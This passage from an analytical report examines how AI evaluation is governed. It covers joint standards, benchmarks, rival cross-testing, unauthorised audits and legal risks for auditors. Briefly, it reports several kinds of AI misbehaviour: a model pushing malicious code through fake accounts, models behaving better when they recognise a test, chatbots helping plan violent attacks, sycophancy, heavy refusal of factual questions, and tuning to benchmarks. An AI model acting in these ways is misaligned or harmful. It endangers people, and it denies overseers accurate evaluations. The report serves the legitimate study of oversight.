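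The main disagreement is about why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and greater awareness of being evaluated. In AISI's replays, the newer models attacked less but also more often said they were being tested. Customers will benefit if the reason is better training, but the improvement may disappear in ordinary use if it depends on the models recognising a test.

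Both explanations could be partly right, and neither organisation is neutral. Anthropic would like to show that its training has fixed the problem. AISI's October investigation covers only Mythos 5's part in the incident and leaves the institute's own security to other documents, so its readers learn much less about the flaws in the test than about those in the model.

### Who checks the institute

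AISI was candid about its errors in its first report, but it was reporting on itself, much as a developer does when it discloses an incident. Outsiders could check some of the report, because the agent's proposed code change was public and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. It is harder for them to examine the transcripts from all 122 runs and AISI's decisions about security.

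In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still settling its scope. METR has the skills, but AISI would be choosing a reviewer that it helps fund. Anthropic published clearer terms for METR's separate investigation of incidents at Anthropic, which let employees discuss confidential information. AISI could offer METR the same, including access to the staff who approved the test.

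AISI is part of a government department, so it also answers to a minister, whom Parliament can question. Members of Parliament could ask why the institute kept internet access open for so long, though they would need technical help to judge the answer. Air accident investigators are a better model because they work separately from the bodies that run and regulate flights, but AI testing has no equivalent. The Record reports that the incidents have also raised questions about liability. If the maintainer had approved the code, users of the code might have had claims against both the company that built the model and the government, which had switched off the model's filters.

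## Consortia, shared standards and rivals testing each other

A government institute that works alone chooses its own tests and reports on its own mistakes, as a company does. Companies, evaluators and governments can pool their work so that no single organisation controls a test or writes its rules. But a group can do only what its members agree to, and they may agree on whatever is comfortable for all of them.

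### How the voting rule shapes a shared standard

Suppose five developers are writing a joint standard on how long outside evaluators should get with a model before release. The most they would accept is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks. If all five have to agree, the standard can't exceed 2 weeks, but if a majority is enough, it could be 6, because three would accept that.

A standard that needs everyone's consent also tends to get weaker as the group grows. If each developer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12 weeks, *n* limits divide the 12 weeks into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The lowest limit comes at the end of the first stretch, so on average it is

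12 / (*n* + 1) weeks

That is 2.4 weeks for four developers and 1.2 for nine, while the median limit stays at about 6 weeks on average. Majority voting helps less than this suggests if membership is voluntary, because an outvoted developer can leave. Developers can also avoid the problem by promising "sufficient time", which they can all sign because each can interpret it differently.

Setting standards jointly can strengthen them when the group's members are the ones making demands. An evaluator that insists on the right to publish its findings may lose the work to a less demanding one. If every qualified evaluator insists on that right, the developer has no one else to invite. The effect of setting standards jointly therefore depends on who belongs to the group, who pays and who decides.

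| Form | Who belongs | Who pays for the testing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Developers | The developer that wants an assessment | The member companies |
| Benchmark consortium | Companies, academics and non-profits | The consortium and its sponsors | An open working group, mostly by consensus |
| Evaluators' association | Evaluators | The evaluator's donors, or the developer | The member evaluators |
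| Joint government testing | State institutes | Governments | Mostly the institutes that lead the exercise |

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, called it an industry body that would advance evaluations and support best practice. In its guidance on third-party assessment, the Forum describes practices its members use or have considered, and says these are not prescribed standards.

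The guidance is detailed and sensible about methods. Outsiders who repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. They would usually focus on surprising results and those close to a threshold. Outsiders who review a test's design should ask whether it measures the right thing, since a quiz about pathogens might measure general microbiology knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Those who review the whole safety argument should look for circular reasoning and check whether the developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety.

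The Frontier Model Forum's guidance leaves nearly all the important decisions to the developer. Companies bring in outside assessors "where appropriate" and decide what timing and depth of assessment would be most informative. The guidance recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", whereas Charnock and colleagues want them to have access like an employee's. It doesn't discuss whether assessors may publish their findings.

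It also uses the term "third-party" loosely. Open-ended testing, in which assessors choose their own methods, can involve the developer's own staff if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum considers such testing most valuable for models that have been released or are about to be. A company could follow this advice without ever showing outsiders an internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

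Anthropic and OpenAI have since each promised more than the Forum asked of its members. One would expect this if joint guidance is limited to what the least willing member will accept, although the AI incidents of 2026 may also have changed both companies' minds.

The Forum could have more effect by funding evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first instalment. Evaluators would then depend less on any one client, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did once a central pool paid them. But in Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors. If the developers' own industry body chose who received the money, every evaluator would have a reason to please that body.

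### AILuminate, a benchmark with companies on the committee

MLCommons is a non-profit that grew out of a project to compare the speed of AI systems. Its board includes people from universities and both small and large companies. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests how chatbots respond to requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first full version works.

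MLCommons paid three suppliers to write the prompts. It chose them from more than 25 candidates, six of which submitted full proposals. It then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same collection, each with 1,000 per category. Developers can practise on one set, though its licence forbids training on it. MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for official grades.

A panel of language models judges the responses. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. If developers knew, they could build the same panel into their products to filter out the answers that would lose marks, and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The prompts are harder to keep secret, because MLCommons tests some models through an API, which sends the prompts to the developer's servers, so MLCommons holds some prompts in reserve. If a model does much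 worse on these than on the prompts it has already been tested on, its developer may have tuned it to the test.

Grades are relative to a reference score, except at the very top. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (small by current standards), and uses the worse of their two scores. The relative grades depend on *S* / *R*, where *S* is the percentage of a model's answers that break the benchmark's rules and *R* is the reference percentage. The last column below assumes an invented reference of 4%.

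| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000, if *R* is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* is 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | *S* / *R* is 0.5 or less | 13 to 240 |
| Good | *S* / *R* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 241 to 719 |
| Fair | *S* / *R* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 720 to 1,439 |
| Poor | *S* / *R* is 3 or more | 1,440 or more |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download, which may not be safe enough for a school. At least two such models will always get this grade, even if the whole field does badly. But the standard rises automatically as those models improve, so companies don't have to vote for a stricter one. The grades are also uncertain, because the panel tends to count safe answers as unsafe and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

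Companies have several ways to influence the benchmark. Anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. Its members included staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta and Intel, and one of the paper's three chairs works at Google. Sponsors could have their models included in the first published results. MLCommons also included models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, so the results weren't limited to companies that had paid.

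There is no sign that a company changed a grade. Member companies' preferences are more likely to have affected what the benchmark covers. For instance, it accepts medical or legal advice from a chatbot if the answer includes a disclaimer, and doesn't check whether the advice is right. This rule makes grading more consistent, but it is also easy for companies to satisfy.

The first version also left out expert attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A determined attacker could still easily misuse a model with a high grade. Ghosh and colleagues reported this openly, and MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark for such attacks.

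MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publicise only the official results that MLCommons has published. A developer therefore can't take the practice test twenty times and advertise its best score, which would exploit chance in the same way as the private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But the online practice test uses the same secret panel as the official one, so a developer can learn which responses the panel scores well. The guidelines make no exception for critics, so a university that got alarming results from the practice prompts would break the rules by publishing them.

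### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum released its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in late 2025. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of independent evaluators working in the public interest. The speakers came from METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, among others. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of the US government's institute.

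According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators can at least send the model any prompts they like, and ideally that they can examine its internals. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI could help people misuse biology, applies this by requesting a version of the model without safety filters or safety training. A standard for evaluators can't force a developer to agree to such a request, but it can make a refusal public. If SecureBio considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report.

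AEF-1's independence provisions cover money and control over the analysis. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results and doesn't let developers control its work. It asks some companies to cover its costs, and discloses whether they have. AEF-1 expects evaluators to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio controls the interpretation.

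Evaluators describe their methods in enough detail for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio lists the tests, tools and settings it used, which version of the model it tested and how long it had access. It withholds protected intellectual property and material that would help someone cause harm. Developers can't remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

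SecureBio protects its tests more than the standard requires. It keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't target particular questions. Similar rules would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath, where OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions.

SecureBio and METR staff helped to develop AEF-1. SecureBio has adopted the standard, and METR filled in its checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, but this doesn't ensure that the conditions are good. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the redactions SecureBio describes.

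In all three cases, evaluators report on their own compliance. If METR or Transluce gave an answer that was too favourable to itself, readers would probably find out only if the developer or a member of staff contradicted it. Another member of the Forum could check the answers against the contract, which would take a day or two and need the developer's consent. But the Forum's members know one another well, so an outside reviewer would be more convincing.

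Adan and colleagues measured eight African evaluation projects against AEF-1 and found that none documented all of its minimum conditions. They think few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. The two projects that came closest fell short because they had limited funding, not because a developer obstructed them. The researchers point out that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the resources to meet them. A minimum that suits METR could therefore make a small university team look less independent only because it has less money.

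### Joint testing by government institutes

By late 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had published three joint exercises. The latest, in July 2025, tested AI agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States joined the first two exercises but not this one.

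Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to improve methods for testing agents, which nine governments can agree on more easily than whose models are dangerous. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) has separate analyses for eight languages, including Farsi, Japanese and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili and annotated it.

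The automated judges that marked the agents' behaviour were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which would have been hard for an institute working only in English to discover. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 20% of tasks in both English and Kiswahili, and the judge catches 90% of the leaks in English but only 60% in Kiswahili. If the judge raises no false alarms, the measured leak rates will be 18% in English and 12% in Kiswahili. The agent will look safer in Kiswahili only because the judge misses more of its leaks.

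The people best placed to notice such errors had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Four other institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, and of these only Kenya's had no record of running a model. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored the results with its own tools. Kenya had no documented right to rerun the tests itself.

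National wealth doesn't fully explain this, since Canada isn't recorded as running a model in any of the exercises either. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run one. Most of the nine participants listed on the report's cover relied on the same instruments, so the report doesn't amount to nine independent confirmations.

Smaller partnerships may share control more evenly. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leaked data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. The tests covered five kinds of risk, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and sending internal information to outsiders. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agent, which is easier for two parties than for nine.

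### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each gave the other API access to its models and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The models tested were already public, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared.

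| Tester | Models tested | Results that favoured the rival | Results that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude was good at following the developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, and at protecting secrets | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, and resisted some attacks on its safeguards less well than o3 |
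| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of the tests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks |

Anthropic also found that every model except o3, including its own, was sometimes sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

A competitor has a lot of room to choose what to emphasise, as the 70% figure shows. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 35 wrong. The second model's developer can truthfully report that the first model refused 70% of the questions, and the first model's developer can just as truthfully report that the second made seven times as many errors. OpenAI reported both refusals and errors, including that its own models refused less but gave more wrong answers. Wojciech Zaremba,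 a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the right balance was probably somewhere in the middle.

Rivals make useful testers because their staff have trained similar models and seen them fail, so they know where to look and which excuses to doubt. Rivals also don't depend on each other for fees. But each company had developed its tests mostly on its own models, which could distort a comparison in either direction. A company may have already fixed the faults its tests detect, which would make its own models look better, or kept the tests on which its models did worst, which would make the rival's look better. Both companies warned readers against treating the results as exact comparisons.

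Competitors have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults, but OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to hold back. If OpenAI had published a harsh or unfair report on Anthropic, Anthropic could have responded with one of its own. Each company's favourable findings about the other are some evidence of honesty, since publishing them could drive customers to its rival. They could also mean that each company was lenient to avoid retaliation.

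Two companies that work in similar ways are also likely to overlook the same things. Neither examined how the other used unreleased models internally or whether its staff responded to warnings, and neither would have welcomed those questions about itself. An evaluator with no models of its own can raise them without facing the same scrutiny.

The arrangement also depended on commercial relations between the two companies. In late July, about a month before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but OpenAI had no guarantee other than that statement.

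## Audits made without the developer's permission

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models only while both companies allowed it, but journalists, academics and campaigners often audit AI systems without asking permission. They open an ordinary account, use the product as a customer would and publish what they find. The company can't choose the auditor, set the scope or approve the text, but it doesn't have to show the auditor anything more than a customer would see.

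### How these audits work

Many auditors use scripted test accounts. The auditor invents a user, such as a 13-year-old boy, opens accounts in his name and writes the questions in advance so that every chatbot gets the same ones. Someone then follows written rules to sort the answers into categories such as "refused" or "gave usable help". In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used this method with CNN to test whether ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation* describes four scripted questions per scenario, with only the last two seeking practical help.

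A chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so some auditors repeat their queries many times. Education Week (2025) describes CCDH's *Fake Friend* study of ChatGPT, which used 20 prewritten prompts for each of three invented teenagers. Its 1,200 responses therefore came from only 60 different prompts. CCDH judged 638 of them (53%) harmful.

Other auditors ask users to donate their data. For a collection called WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and gathered about a million. Unlike invented conversations, donated ones show what people ask in practice. But people who accept such an offer may differ from other users, and someone in distress is probably less likely to volunteer.

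An auditor can also compare a company's promises with its conduct. The auditor finds a dated promise, decides what would count as keeping it, and then tests the product or searches the public record. CCDH tested ChatGPT against OpenAI's promises to protect children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where a simulated child seemed to be in crisis.

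Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, took the second route. It compared OpenAI's conduct with the 20 concessions that two state attorneys general had secured. It credited OpenAI where the evidence allowed, citing court testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. It also noted that the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises a review at least once a year, had not changed for 17 months, although OpenAI could have reviewed it and made no changes without outsiders knowing. The group couldn't find out whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

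Finally, some auditors grade companies from published documents, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

With all these methods, the auditor examines the product that people use, including its filters, and can look into harms that the developer never asked anyone to study. But an auditor with a customer's account can't test an unreleased model, examine its training or see how staff use it. The Nightingale Collective discovered what OpenAI's internal agents had been doing only because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public wiki.

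### COMPAS and Gender Shades

Two audits from before the chatbot era show how much outsiders can learn without the developer's permission, and how a company can dispute an audit's conclusions without challenging its data.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that made it, kept the formula secret. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Its main analysis covered about 7,200 people.

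| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because, as the third row shows, a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

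Both were reading the data correctly. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *m* the share of reoffenders that the software misses, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Out of every person in the group, the software correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*). For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*) / *v* wrong ones, and these fall on the 1 − *p* who don't reoffend. The share of them it wrongly flags is therefore

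*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Even if *v* had been 60% and *m* 40% for both groups, the software would still have wrongly flagged 42% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 26% of the white ones. No adjustment could equalise all three measures while the groups' rates of new charges differed, unless the predictions were perfect. ProPublica had found a real burden on Black defendants, but whether it counted as bias depended on the measure of fairness chosen.

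In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They built a test set of 1,270 faces of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people.

| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men | Error for darker-skinned women | Error for darker-skinned women in a follow-up |
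|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

IBM replied that a new version was coming and that its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 3.5% in IBM's own test. Microsoft said it was working on the problem, and Face++ didn't reply. In 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up using the original faces. All three companies had improved, though IBM by much less than its own figure suggested. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. The three companies' improvements are fairly good evidence that the publicity made a difference, although the companies may partly have tuned their programs to faces like those in the test.

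Gebru, a co-author, worked at Microsoft's research division at the time, but the paper still reported Microsoft's 20.8%. Anyone who obtained the photographs could rerun the test.

### Recent tests of chatbots and image generators

Eight of the ten chatbots tested were willing to help users plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They assisted in about 75% of the responses and discouraged the user in 12%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of an attack. In one exchange about choosing a long-range rifle, DeepSeek ended its reply with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

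Meta said it had fixed the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had released newer models since the tests. A company can nearly always say it has a newer model, because chatbots change every few months and a study takes time to publish. This objection would be more convincing if the company ran the same questions on the new model and published the answers. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour but still "eyebrow-raising".

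PBS reported that OpenAI didn't directly address the findings of *Fake Friend*, but said it was working on getting "these kinds of scenarios right". In October 2025, CCDH tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o with 120 prompts, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI gave a fuller reply this time, objecting that CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the study missed improvements made that month. The first objection is a good one, because the main advantage of an outside audit is that it tests what customers get.

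The study was also weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. If the two models had been equally likely to give harmful answers, and the answers were independent, a gap of at least 11 harmful answers would still have turned up about 15% of the time. The study did give good evidence that both models often failed on these prompts.

In its later study, *Safety Not Found* (2026), CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children to be harmful. The figure doubled to 82% when CCDH used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The fall from 53% in the earlier study to 41% is not evidence of progress, because the two studies used different questions.

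Auditors sometimes report good results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested popular chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it might have gained more from a bad result.

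Academic auditors are sometimes more cautious about their results than campaigners are. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which researchers posed as teenagers in three scenarios used to train health workers, involving self-harm, sexual assault and drug use. Some chatbots failed to refer the supposed teenager to suitable help. But the researchers hadn't compared the chatbots with real clinicians, and one of them, Brewster, cautioned that this made it "hard to make a general statement about quality".

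### What a failure rate on chosen prompts means

The 53% harmful-response rate in *Fake Friend* covers only ChatGPT's answers to prompts that CCDH wrote to test its safeguards, so all the prompts concerned dangerous subjects. The rate can't be applied to ChatGPT's answers in general, or even to its answers to teenagers. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we also need to know how often people have conversations like these.

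Suppose the chatbot fails in 53% of such conversations and never in any others.

| Share of all conversations that resemble the test | Failure rate across all conversations | Failures per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.53% | 5.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.053% | 530,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0053% | 53,000 |

The shares in the table are invented, but they show how a company can describe a product as safe 99.9% of the time while a campaigner describes the same product as failing more than half the time. The first figure covers all users, but the second matters more to the parents of a teenager who is asking about self-harm.

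Outsiders rarely know how common a problem is among an AI system's users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 800 million users that PBS mentions, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Only OpenAI has the data behind this estimate, so nobody else can check it.

The 53% is also less precise than 1,200 responses would suggest. If those responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But if a prompt that fails once nearly always fails, the study is effectively a test of 60 prompts, and the margin is about 13 points. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the chatbot answers it but gives little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

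Auditors can measure ordinary use when a product's output is public. In January 2026, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on the social network X over 11 days. Of these, 101 appeared to sexualise children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a sampling range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images of all kinds. It didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the images altered a photograph of a real person without consent. X had restricted the feature by the time CCDH published the estimate. The sample was much stronger evidence than a failure rate on scripted prompts, but auditors can't take such a sample from private conversations.

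### Grading companies with the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew about.

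The scoring uses the American grade-point scale, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none. Each area's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company got more than a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or whether it is an average of A's and F's. The letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so the scorecard gives it a C, although the text of the same document gives it a C+.

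Only five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, the difference between an A and an F on that indicator would move the area's score by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87, so their order could easily depend on which of them answered the survey.

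The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. For an earlier edition, in 2025, Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) told the institute that it had commissioned independent testing before release. It then explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations it preferred not to name. Nobody could check this answer, and it isn't clear that any testing had taken place.

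Still, the survey can reveal facts that companies don't otherwise publicise. In the same round, OpenAI disclosed that it had the final say over what its system cards included from outside testers' reports. In 2026 it was the only company to explain how outside testing fitted with its own internal use of a model, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Reviewers then criticised this delay, so a company can lose credit for honestly answering a question that its rivals avoided.

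The institute isn't neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement. On another, companies gain marks if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company whose leaders sincerely think the risks are small will lose marks for saying so.

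The reviewers include Sneha Revanur, head of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, an academic who called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute chose its reviewers partly for having no conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that any of them has a financial stake in the result. But reviewers who already hold strong views may interpret limited evidence to fit those views.

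These views probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. A panel that thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet will give everyone poor marks for existential safety, and the best grade in that area was a D+. It can still see that Anthropic has published a detailed safety framework and Mistral has published none. The Index is therefore more useful for comparing what companies disclose than for judging whether any of them is safe enough.

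### What campaigners gain from a bad result

Campaigners need attention, and alarming numbers get more of it than reassuring ones. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that OpenAI's new model, which the company had called safer, had done worse in testing than its predecessor. If he meant the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the evidence was weak. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that CCDH credited its independence to public support and asked for donations to fund its research.

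The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also uses its findings in its campaigns. Its petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* cites the study of violent attacks and collects signatures and email addresses for those campaigns. CCDH also says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The group would lose a lot if its next study found that ChatGPT's safeguards worked. That doesn't make its tests wrong, and a group that believes children are in danger has good reason to tell legislators and courts.

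A campaigner can inflate a failure rate by publishing selectively, just as a developer can inflate a score. Suppose a group writes five sets of 60 prompts, and the chatbot's true failure rate on each is 30%. The standard error for one set is about 5.9 points, and the highest of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true rate. If the group publishes only that result, the published failure rate will be about 37% on average. The effect is larger when the sets differ in difficulty, because the group can keep the hardest ones.

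CCDH wrote of *Safety Not Found* that the stakes were too high for safeguards "to fail even once". That is an understandable demand from a campaigner, but no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could meet that standard, and no number of tests could prove that one did. A limit such as one failure in 1,000 attempts would give the company a target and let others check whether it had met it.

Some groups work with the companies they judge. Common Sense Media, which rates products for families, has given several AI products poor ratings for children. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the two backed a joint ballot proposal in California on children's use of AI. Working together may produce better rules, but it also gives Common Sense Media a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

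Auditors of public products can earn trust more easily than most invited evaluators. They can announce in advance which results they will report, record the date and the product's version, and publish every prompt and response. Anyone with an account can then repeat the test, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. An auditor may still want to keep some prompts private, as SecureBio does with its tasks, so that the company can't fix only the responses to published prompts.

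### Terms of service, lawsuits and subpoenas

Auditors who don't need a developer's permission to test a model can still break the developer's terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Research into how easily people can do that would break such terms, even if its only purpose was to warn the public. OpenAI also required its approval for any use connected with national security, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it.

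Companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator could produce images very close to scenes from films. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

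Researchers who risk losing their accounts may choose safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues report that some pick milder attacks or share their findings only with friends. Much of the early research focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download them and so had no account to lose. The public may therefore know most about the models whose developers are least able to stop a test.

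Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorisation, or under a section of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over its reports about hate speech on the platform, alleging that the group had broken X's terms by collecting data and had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that it was about punishing CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. Even a group that wins has to pay lawyers and spend months on its defence.

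Data donation offers only partial protection. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, had about 1,500 volunteers install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in 2021 after Instagram's owner, Facebook, told it that the add-on broke the company's terms. Facebook said it had no intention of suing, but AlgorithmWatch decided it couldn't risk a fight with a company of that size.

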